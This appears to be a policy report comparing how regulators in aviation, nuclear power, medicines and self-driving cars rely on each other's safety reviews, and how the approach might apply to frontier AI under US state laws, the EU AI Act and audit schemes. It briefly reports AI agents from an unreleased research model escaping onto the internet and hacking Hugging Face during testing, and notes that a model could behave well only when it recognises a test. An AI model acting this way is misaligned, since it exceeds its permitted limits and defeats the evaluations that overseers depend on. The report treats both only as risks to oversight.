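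Defenders of management certificates can reply that some claims in a safety case are about the company, and a reader of the case can't check them. Suppose the testers discarded four batches of attempts before reporting a fifth with no failures. The safety case would look flawless, but an auditor with access to the logs could find the other four. An auditor can also check whether the company tested the version it released, and whether its staff ban the people its monitoring system flags. These practices tend to carry over from one model to the next, so one audit can support several safety cases.

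The reply is convincing as long as nobody treats the certificate as a judgment of the model itself. Medical device regulators use the shared audit to replace some of their factory inspections, but they still review risky devices separately. An AI regulator could likewise accept a foreign audit as evidence that the company had run and reported its tests properly. It would still need somebody to read the safety argument about the model, which an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't include.

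## Regulators that build on each other's safety reviews

Some regulators read each other's safety arguments. In aviation, nuclear power and medicines, a regulator often starts from a foreign regulator's judgement of a whole design and then makes its own decision. A new UN regulation on self-driving cars goes further, because one country's approval of a safety case will normally count in every other country that applies the regulation. The regulation should take effect in early 2027 and is the closest precedent for sharing a safety case for a frontier model.

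### An American airliner in Europe

Before an airline can fly a new type of aeroplane, the maker needs a type certificate, a regulator's finding that the design meets its safety rules. Boeing gets its certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA validates the design, meaning that it issues its own certificate but leaves most of the checking to the FAA. For Airbus, EASA certifies the design first and the FAA validates it. The agencies revise their joint procedures every few years, and the version on the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page took effect in June 2025.

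EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* provide for several levels of review. EASA accepts some approvals, such as those for many standard parts, without issuing anything itself. For simple projects, called "basic", it issues a certificate after little more than a check of the paperwork. All other projects go through technical validation, in which EASA's engineers examine the features that made the project non-basic. This normally includes completely new airliners.

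A project can be non-basic because it uses new technology or needs an exemption from a rule. It is also non-basic if it touches a subject on a published list of "safety emphasis items". EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* is 20 pages long and includes multicore processors and how serious it is when an aeroplane runs off the runway. The FAA keeps a matching list for European aeroplanes. Subjects tend to get on these lists because the two authorities read a rule differently or because one of them is especially worried about the subject.

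AI regulators could easily copy the idea of listing subjects they will always examine themselves. The AI Office, for example, might accept another institute's hacking tests but announce that it will always review how a developer checked for test awareness. Developers would then know in advance what to prepare. The weakness is that someone has to recognise when a project involves a listed subject, and the second regulator usually learns what is new about a design from the company and the first regulator.

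### How two authorities approved the 737 MAX

The FAA and EASA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's type certificate, which dates from 1967, rather than applying for a new one for the MAX. A maker that amends a certificate must generally meet current rules for the parts it changes significantly. Older rules can still apply to parts that the change doesn't affect, or for which meeting the current rules would be impractical. The MAX therefore kept an older cockpit warning system than a completely new airliner could have had.

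The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a misfire within seconds. On that assumption a misfire was not catastrophic, so the strictest reliability requirement did not apply and one sensor was enough. During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA engineers who certified the aeroplane later said they hadn't known about this change. In both accidents, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down again and again, and the pilots did not regain control.

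The mistake resembles the one in the blackout case. Even if tests had confirmed everything Boeing wrote about the software's behaviour, it would still have been wrong to conclude "not catastrophic" from that behaviour.

EASA's review came fairly close to the problem. Its engineers noticed that the thumb switches pilots use to adjust the tail surface were too weak in some flight conditions, and EASA accepted this because training would cover it. But Boeing had not presented MCAS as critical to safety, so EASA had little reason to study it in depth. In October 2019, a review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. The team also criticised assessing an amended design change by change, since changes can interact with each other and with old parts nobody is reviewing.

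EASA was still using the older, more cautious procedures when it missed the flaw, so the accidents can't be blamed on the two authorities' later agreement to trust each other more. ISHN's *US, Europe update aviation safety agreement* describes the agreement's revision, which increased acceptance of approvals without technical involvement by the second authority. The authorities signed the revision in September 2017, and it took effect six months later, about a year after EASA had approved the MAX.

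After the second crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA for this aeroplane. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and on reviewing more of the design than the changes required. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some conditions of its own. Boeing also agreed to develop an additional source of the sensor data that had wrongly triggered MCAS.

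Some of the extra caution has lasted. In April 2022 the FAA added an entry to its *Safety Emphasis Item (SEI) List* for European airliners, according to the list's revision history. The entry covers whether critical systems differ enough that a backup won't fail for the same reason as the main system. That year's changes also include human factors, the study of how people such as pilots behave. Sassofia (2026), a training company, writes that EASA is now much more involved in new Boeing programmes such as the 777X, particularly in flight controls and human factors. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to lead an international re-examination of how authorities amend old certificates.

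The amended certificate is the most worrying part of this history for frontier AI. Developers often build a new model on an older one, and the European Code of Practice reduces some duties for models that resemble earlier ones. A developer could honestly describe ten small changes to tools, memory and training without anyone asking about their combined effect. The second regulator would need to see the safety argument for the whole model, even if it checked only the new parts.

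### Reactors

Nuclear regulators have traditionally relied on each other much less. In December 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the revised design of the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor. That month Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the design only an interim approval, with 51 issues still to resolve. Westinghouse then stopped work on the British review because it had no British customer, and ONR didn't close the last issue until March 2017.

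The difference is partly legal. American rules contain many detailed requirements, so a company mostly needs to show that it has met them. ONR also requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and even a careful American approval doesn't show that.

Regulators cooperating on newer reactors try to share the technical work without addressing the legal questions. The NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission agreed in 2019 to work together on advanced reactors, and ONR joined them in March 2024. Their main shared project is the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi.

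In April 2025 the Canadian commission licensed a power company to build a BWRX-300 reactor at Darlington in Ontario. A month later the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to the NRC to build one at Clinch River in Tennessee. The American reviewers had already worked with the Canadians on questions common to both projects, such as how to judge a reactor building whose walls are made of concrete between steel plates. They still had to examine the Tennessee site, including its earthquake and flood risks, and check the design against American law. The Canadian licence covered only construction, so the operator would need further approval before running the reactor.

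In September 2025 Britain and the United States went further with the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, which lets each country's regulator use the other's completed assessment to support its own. The two regulators aim to review a design within two years and license a site within one. The British government said licensing a project would typically take about two years instead of three or four.

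Those figures are targets, and the regulators don't appear to have published a measured saving. The saving would be hard to calculate, because any two of these regulators have reviewed few of the same designs and the company may cause a delay, as it did with the AP1000.

Regulators that work together can also become harder to satisfy. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators issued a joint statement about the EPR, a large French-designed reactor, because its everyday control systems were too closely connected to its safety systems. The designers couldn't easily dismiss a joint objection as one regulator's eccentricity, and they changed the design. AI regulators that had read the same safety case could similarly join in pressing a reluctant developer to run another test.

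### Medicines

Medicines regulators can share reviews more easily because many of them accept applications in the same format, the Common Technical Document. They may review an application one after the other or at the same time.

Under Britain's International Recognition Procedure for medicines, which began in January 2024, regulators review a product one after the other. A company with an approval from a trusted regulator, such as those of the EU, the United States or Japan, sends the British regulator its application and the foreign regulator's assessment report. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days if the case is simple and the approval recent, and within 110 days otherwise. It reads the foreign regulator's reasoning, looks for reasons the conclusion might not hold in Britain, and settles the British leaflet and risk management plan. It can still refuse approval.

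In Project Orbis, regulators in several countries review a cancer medicine at the same time. The FDA started the project in 2019, and its partners now include the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain. In the fullest version, the company applies to all the participating regulators within about a month, and they discuss the application while they are still reviewing it. In the lightest version, the FDA has already finished its review and shares it with the others.

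The first application was for a combination of two drugs, lenvatinib and pembrolizumab, to treat advanced cancer of the womb. The American, Australian and Canadian regulators all approved it on 17 September 2019. They based their decisions mainly on results from 94 trial patients, 38% of whom saw their tumours shrink or disappear. The trial had no comparison group, so all three regulators wanted more evidence after approval. A larger trial then showed that patients on the combination lived longer than those on chemotherapy.

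Orbis mostly reduces waiting time. In its first year, the median review took 4.2 months in the United States and 4.4 months in the partner countries, and companies typically applied to the partners within weeks of applying in the United States. Smaller markets had often waited much longer because companies applied there last.

The three regulators decided separately but used data from the same 94 patients, so their separate decisions would not have helped much if the trial had been misleading. They could at least compare doubts before any of them had announced a decision, which is harder when the second regulator starts from the first one's finished approval.

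Parallel review would suit frontier AI better than sequential review. Under current rules, the main European and American documents for a new model are due at about the same time, and a model often launches in many countries on the same day. If the AI Office and a future Californian regulator could discuss a safety case before release, the developer would answer each question once and both would see the answer.

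### Self-driving cars

Car regulators often accept each other's decisions, whereas the regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines share files and reasoning but decide for themselves. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a country approves a type of vehicle or part against a UN regulation. The agreement's current text requires other countries that apply the regulation to accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking", unless the regulation itself provides otherwise (United Nations, 2016). For example, a headlamp approved in Italy can be sold in Japan without a Japanese test.

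That works well for headlamps because a laboratory can measure them. The new regulation on automated driving applies the same system to an argument. It covers vehicles that do all the driving in at least some conditions, such as on motorways. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case and show that the driving system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks, and monitor its cars once they are on the road.

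The rules also include tests, but these matter less than usual. Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

#### When it takes effect

The UN forum for vehicle rules approved the regulation in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the rules the first global ones for fully autonomous driving. The regulation isn't in force yet, so nobody has relied on a foreign approval under it. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to what will be Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The secretary of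 the UN working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

#### From Germany to Japan

Suppose Germany and Japan both apply the regulation, and a manufacturer wants to sell a driverless taxi in both countries. The manufacturer takes its safety case to the German authority, which reads it, audits the company and has the taxi tested, possibly by an outside laboratory. If the authority approves the taxi, the agreement makes it responsible for every aspect of the approval.

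The Japanese authority then normally has to let the taxi onto its market. It can ask Germany for the information behind the decision, and Germany must send it. So the Japanese engineers can read the safety case, but they can't demand additions to it.

If Japan finds that the taxi doesn't meet the regulation, it tells Germany, which must make sure the problem is fixed. Japan can ban the taxi in the meantime if it considers the danger serious enough. Germany must suspend or withdraw the approval if the manufacturer hasn't corrected a technical fault within three months, or within up to six months if no other country objects to an extension.

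These rules assume that Japan can demonstrate a fault. If a headlamp is too dim, a second laboratory can measure it. But suppose the taxi hasn't hit anyone, and the Japanese engineers think the safety case includes too little about cyclists without lights, while the German engineers disagree. Japan would have to claim that the taxi breaks the regulation because the safety case is unconvincing, and Germany could answer that judging the safety case was its job.

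The official guidance may not settle such disputes. A draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking account of differences between countries. It would allow several approaches without presuming that any is better. One company might compare its system with a model of an ideal driver, and another might list how a good driver behaves in each situation. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), so the first manufacturers could apply before it is final.

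A country that objects to the arrangement can refuse to apply the regulation at all, or stop applying it after giving a year's notice. Either choice affects every car the regulation covers, even if the disagreement is about only one.

#### Who needs to be able to read the case

During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rule on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. This saves small countries a lot of money, because they don't need their own experts in machine learning. But without those experts, they couldn't tell a good safety case from a bad one if they asked to see the file.

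Manufacturers can often choose where to apply, so they have some reason to pick a lenient authority. Countries recognized this problem early. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British drafting paper from October 2024 on information sharing, peer review and mutual recognition, and one from the car industry a year later on how recognition should work. If AI regulators ever accepted each other's decisions, peer review would be worthwhile, because one regulator's poor review could get a model approved everywhere.

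#### The version without recognition

The United States and China don't take part in the 1958 system. They belong to a 1998 agreement, under which countries write common technical rules but don't have to accept each other's approvals. The forum adopted a parallel set of rules on automated driving under that agreement, and these also require a safety case. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, each country is expected to start putting some or all of the rules into its own law, and to give notice if it can't.

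Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that Chinese standards will build on the global rules with more detailed requirements, including better training for users. A note from the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says that under the draft, authorities in this agreement may also ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. A manufacturer could therefore reuse most of its German safety case in China, but it would have to convince the Chinese authorities separately.

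The 1998 version is the more realistic model for frontier AI. Governments could agree on what a safety case must contain, which would give developers a common core. Each government could still keep its own annex and make its own decision.

#### Problems after adoption

Countries have continued to find gaps in the text since June. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that says some requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. Two authorities could fill such a gap differently and each believe it had followed the regulation.

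Japan raised a problem closer to frontier AI. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Japan's paper says that people can't easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour, or find the cause of an accident. It proposes that countries first identify the issues and then consider special requirements. The closest precedent for sharing a safety case was therefore written without a settled approach to systems like language models.

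Another British paper considers approving the driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell one system to several manufacturers without repeating the whole assessment. The paper warns that the requirements are hard to split, that the supplier might withhold information from the manufacturer, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A company that builds a product on somebody else's AI model faces the same problems. One of the paper's suggestions is to test the system in actual vehicles. Critics of modular safety cases similarly want to judge an AI model in the setting where it is used.

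### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

| | US and EU aircraft | UK, US and Canadian reactors | Medicines | Cars under the 1958 Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators share | The first authority's findings | Technical reviews | The application, and reviews of it | The approval itself |
| What the second regulator examines | New or disputed features; more if it is worried | The site, local law and open technical questions | Whether the conclusion holds locally; in Orbis, the full application | Nothing by default, though it can ask for the file |
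| Can it refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by not applying the regulation, or by acting on a fault |
| Who answers for the approval | Each authority for its own certificate | Each regulator for its own licence | Each regulator for its own decision | The authority that granted it |

The last row describes public responsibility. The company usually pays first, as when Boeing agreed in 2021 to a settlement with the US government worth more than $2.5 billion. But public responsibility affects how carefully officials read a safety file. EASA had approved the MAX in its own name, so it couldn't leave the repair to the FAA. A Japanese official who only receives a German approval for a taxi has less reason to spend a month reviewing the file, although a crash in Osaka would still be a problem for the Japanese government.

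An AI regulator that wants to save work and keep this incentive should sign its own decision, as EASA does, even if it takes most of the findings from someone else. Writing a short explanation of what it relied on and what it checked would make it harder to sign without reading the findings.

### Where frontier models differ

These industries mostly have more time than frontier AI does. ONR took more than five years, including the pause, to close the AP1000's issues, and even the quickest British route for a medicine takes up to 60 days. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by December it was reporting on a version of Mythos 5.2. A second regulator that waited for the first to finish could approve a model that the developer was about to replace.

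Regulators could approve the way a company makes changes instead of approving every version. The Netherlands has proposed something like this for AI in cars, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs also lists. The manufacturer would run a management system covering its data, model development, testing and updates, partly so that it wouldn't need a new approval for each update. This would let regulators keep up with AI developers, but it has the same limits as a management certificate. Boeing's decision to strengthen MCAS on the MAX is another reason for caution, because it was the sort of change that a company makes during normal development.

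Frontier models also serve many countries at once, so one regulator's refusal does less to protect its own public. When EASA grounded the MAX, European passengers were safer. But if the AI Office took a model off the European market, a criminal in Ohio could still use it to attack a hospital in Hamburg. AI regulators therefore have more reason than aviation regulators to worry about each other's approvals and to raise objections before release.

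A simultaneous release also means that no country can learn from another's experience. A regulator that approves a medicine a year after the Americans can look at what happened to American patients. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes correct a fault everywhere within a day, while the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The developer can't do the same for copies of the model that people have downloaded.

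The hardest difference to overcome is that frontier AI has no settled acceptance criterion. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure of a system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The standard of a competent and careful driver is much vaguer, but people know roughly what it means, and there are many accidents to study. The European Commission recently presented research that tested possible warning signs on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

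AI companies today largely choose the standards they are assessed against. If AI regulators signed an agreement like the 1958 one now, each would be promising to accept a foreign regulator's finding that a company had met such a standard.

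## Legal routes for one frontier AI file to count in several places

No government has promised to accept another's judgement of a frontier model, but lawmakers have written narrower clauses under which complying with one set of rules can count as complying with another. The broadest one enacted, in Illinois, covers only federal rules that Congress hasn't yet passed. For now, companies save more work by writing documents that satisfy several laws at once, which they can do without anyone's permission.

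### Following a federal rule instead

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow a federal rule in place of a state one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic procedure in all three. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as adequate, and a developer then declares that it will follow that document. The state treats the developer as complying with the matching state duty for as long as it follows the document, and treats a failure to follow it as a violation of state law.

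This is a form of equivalence, because the state judges whether the federal rule protects people as well as its own does. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days, or within 24 hours if lives were in danger. California normally allows 15 days, so it could designate the federal rule, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours and probably couldn't. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule in California would break California law if it reported an incident on day 12, even though it would have met the state's own deadline.

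The federal document can be voluntary guidance, but a developer that declares it will follow the guidance could then face a state penalty for ignoring it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the federal rule | Incident reporting at least about as strict as the state's; aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same, plus equivalent ways of dealing with catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
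| Does the state have to designate one? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, if one qualifies |
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, as far as the developer meets the federal rule |
| Does the developer still send incident reports to the state? | Not required | Yes, a copy at the same time | Not required |

The California Legislature's federal option covers incident reports but not frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal use, which are in a different section. A developer that followed a federal rule would still have to produce all three for California. The federal option in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is just as narrow, but New York would still receive a copy of each incident report, while California might have to wait for federal officials to pass one on.

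The Illinois General Assembly went further by letting a federal rule also replace frameworks and yearly audits, but the federal rule would have to require audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, even though Illinois's own auditors don't directly check it. It is also unclear how much the federal rule would replace. If it didn't require developers to disclose their owners, Illinois and a developer could disagree about whether the developer still owed its ownership statement.

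None of the three clauses covers a foreign regulator or another state. A model report that had satisfied the AI Office wouldn't count in Illinois. An incident report filed in New York wouldn't count in California either, although the developer could send the same text to both states.

The clauses may be more useful to the states in court than they have been to developers so far. Judges can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress hasn't expressly overridden it. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make this less likely because they let the state and federal rules work together. They wouldn't help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

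So far the states have saved developers more work by copying each other. New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the core duties are nearly identical but only Illinois requires audits.

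### The Illinois bill that would have accepted Europe's code

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have accepted foreign rules. It offered developers protection from liability instead of imposing a duty. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it, and had published a transparency report at release.

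A critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. The protection didn't cover smaller harms, so if a model injured 99 people and did less than $1 billion in damage, the victims could sue as usual.

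The bill gave developers several ways to qualify using work they had done for someone else:

- A developer with a similar safety protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice.
- A developer with a similar protocol could instead sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing and let the agency publish information about tests of released models.
- A developer could comply with another state's "substantially similar" framework.

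These conditions were very easy to meet. A developer could satisfy the European option by agreeing to the Code, even if it didn't then follow it. Under a literal reading, a company could have kept its protection in Illinois even if the AI Office had fined it for a bad model report. A federal testing agreement would have counted regardless of the test results. And a company could probably have claimed protection from lawsuits in Illinois just by obeying California's law, which it had to do anyway.

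The bill would also have let a developer reuse a protocol or report for a later model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. The developer would have judged whether its own changes mattered, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026, and the Senate later extended the bill's committee deadline to 24 April (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill in April. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes an account of the outrage that followed, in which Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic backed a different bill. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield.

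Later that month the legislature passed SB 315, which is now law in Illinois. SB 315 contains no liability shield and does not change people's existing rights to sue. It also omits the earlier idea of accepting the EU's Code or another state's framework.

A state could accept European documents without also shielding anyone from lawsuits. Illinois, for example, could let a developer file its European framework and model report in place of the state's documents, as long as the state received the full text. Illinois would then get a justification of the model's risks, which state law doesn't require.

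California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a federal testing contract barred a company from publishing a result, the company could probably leave that result out of its Californian transparency report, and California would then have less evidence because of the federal testing.

### Foreign assessors under the EU's AI Act

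EU member states authorise organisations called "notified bodies" to check certain products before sale. Article 39 of the AI Act allows a body outside the EU to do the same work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the European requirements or equivalent ones. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States wouldn't be enough as it stands, because AI isn't one of the six sectors it covers.

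Article 39 doesn't cover frontier models as such, because notified bodies don't approve general-purpose models. They check some "high-risk" AI systems, including certain systems that identify people by their faces, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside check. The developer of a frontier model answers directly to the AI Office, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

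A foreign body could still assess a frontier model indirectly. Suppose a company built the model into a device that diagnoses cancer, and an American body assessed the device under some future agreement. The assessors would have to consider whether the model made dangerous mistakes about patients. The AI Office would learn almost nothing from their approval about whether the same model could help a criminal attack a power grid.

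Foreign testers can contribute to a European filing through reliance, which requires neither Article 39 nor a treaty. A developer can put an American laboratory's results in its model report, and the AI Office decides how much weight to give them.

### One auditor for several regulators

An auditor's report may be easier to reuse than a regulator's decision, because any government can read it and draw its own conclusions. The report's usefulness depends on what the auditor had to check.

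Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal use. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The audit report must explain any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

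California and New York could make good use of such a report but would have trouble checking it. Even Illinois normally gets only the redacted version. An auditor who couldn't take notes would have few working papers to show a second regulator, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the auditor from answering questions.

The report would be less useful to the AI Office, because a developer with a weak framework could pass every year by following it.

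Anthropic has proposed an independent review of a developer's safety argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the company's June 2026 framework, under which an evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would judge how rigorous the analysis was and whether the redactions were appropriate, and state any disagreement with the developer's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. Several regulators could use the same review to find weak steps in the argument, then apply their own acceptance criteria.

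SB 813 is a California bill that would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors. The commission would write minimum standards for compliance with state law and more ambitious, voluntary "advanced safety standards". Audits against the advanced standards would come close to reviewing a safety case, because specially qualified auditors would judge whether a system had reached, and would keep, a level of risk appropriate to its uses, its foreseeable misuses and the people it affects.

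A companion bill, AB 1405, would set up a register of auditors, and SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 passed too. By July 2026 the state Senate had approved SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and AB 1405 was waiting in a Senate committee. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough to oversee standards for every industry that uses AI. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because the commission would deal with a handful of companies and a few main risks.

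The first audits may come from a White House accord of 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have another month to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place, so they have to choose their auditors before they have to settle what the controls should achieve. The pledges are voluntary, and nobody has set a date for finishing the audits.

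### Who checks the auditors?

The accord asks for independent assessments but doesn't say who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is right, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

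The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would deal with the problem by licensing auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year to assess whether their frameworks were adequate as well as whether they complied. If Congress passed the bill with a suitable rule on incident reports, Illinois might then have a federal law to designate.

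| | Illinois audit | SB 813 with AB 1405 | Draft federal bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory from 2028 | Proposed in California | Discussion draft | Voluntary, signed by six companies |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and reports | Compliance or, under the advanced standards, the level of risk | Compliance and the adequacy of the framework | Whether safety controls work |
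| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on the result; auditor reports conflicts | Conflicts that impair independence are a ground for suspension | A federal centre sets conflict rules | Not defined |
| Who could stop a bad auditor from working | Nobody under this law | The state, through the register | The federal centre, by revoking the licence | Nobody under the accord |

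Illinois has the stricter independence rules of the two existing arrangements, but its law doesn't expressly forbid auditors from checking their own earlier advice. A company could hire a firm in December 2026, have it help design safety controls during 2027, and then pay it to audit the use of those controls for Illinois in 2028. Desai gives a similar example of an assessor whose objectivity would deserve scrutiny.

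The law does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing would normally rule this out, but auditors of frontier AI have few generally accepted standards. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. The industry groups' complaint is also a good argument for AB 1405's register, since somebody has to decide who is qualified.

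Illinois can penalise a developer that skips its audit, but the Act gives the state no power to fine or bar a careless auditor. SB 813 lists grounds for suspending an auditor, including false statements in an audit report, poor records and failure to follow the standards. Such a list would also help regulators in other states or countries, who could check whether an auditor was in good standing before relying on its report, much as they could with an accredited laboratory.

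### Passing confidential reports between states

Officials could also share what developers have already filed. Sharing matters most for models that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't test them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. The agents got onto the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) uses the incident to argue for sharing.

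California and Illinois allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and to "appropriate" state agencies, which probably means agencies of their own state. Neither law has a similar provision for the regular summaries of internal risk. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities". The law doesn't define that phrase, so it could cover Ohio and perhaps the AI Office.

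Narayan proposes that states share the reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. California and Illinois will receive their own summaries, so the other 47 states would gain the most. But even California could learn something by comparing summaries, because a developer can give one state a fuller summary than another.

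Developers may worry that shared reports will leak. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but it can't exempt them from Ohio's, so Ohio would need its own protection. Sharing wouldn't excuse developers from any filing, but it would let a New York official who noticed a gap in a company's reasoning warn colleagues elsewhere.

### What the companies do

Companies can already reuse a lot of text. A system card written with EU regulators in mind can serve as the transparency report in the three states. The states also require each framework to describe the company's approach to national and international standards and industry best practice, which is a natural place to cite the European Code.

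OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have organised their documents differently. OpenAI uses a single governance framework for California and the EU. This makes it harder for the company to tell the two governments different things, but every important change has to comply with both sets of rules and meet two deadlines.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a common core with a local annex, because it keeps California's definition of "catastrophic risk" in a separate compliance framework. Its risk report can therefore discuss disasters that California's definition leaves out, but readers have to keep track of two meanings of "catastrophic risk". California's Attorney General might also find it harder to prove that a statement in the risk report was misleading about catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

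Google's single-model report on Gemini 4 Argon is the closest of these documents to both a European model report and a safety case. A company could use a similar report in California if the report included the basic facts the state asks for, such as the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company.

Outsiders can't tell how much the companies reuse from their private European filings. If a company gave the AI Office a long argument about cyberattacks and gave California two paragraphs, only the AI Office could compare the two and ask about contradictions.

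## How much a second independent review adds

When several regulators receive the same safety case, they can each review it or share one review. Separate reviews are most useful when the reviewers tend to miss different flaws. If half of what reviewers miss has a common cause, three reviewers together can miss six times as many flaws as three fully independent reviewers would.

### Three reviewers and one flaw

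Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a chance q of missing it. If n reviewers miss things independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

qⁿ

If each independent reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a flaw (q = 0.3), two reviewers both miss it 9% of the time, and three all miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). On these numbers, three such reviews together miss fewer flaws than a single review that misses 5%.

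Reviewers of the same file aren't fully independent, because they read the same words and often rely on the same tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool all of them. Suppose a share b of each reviewer's misses has a cause that affects everybody. The chance that all of them miss the flaw is then

bq + (1 − b)qⁿ

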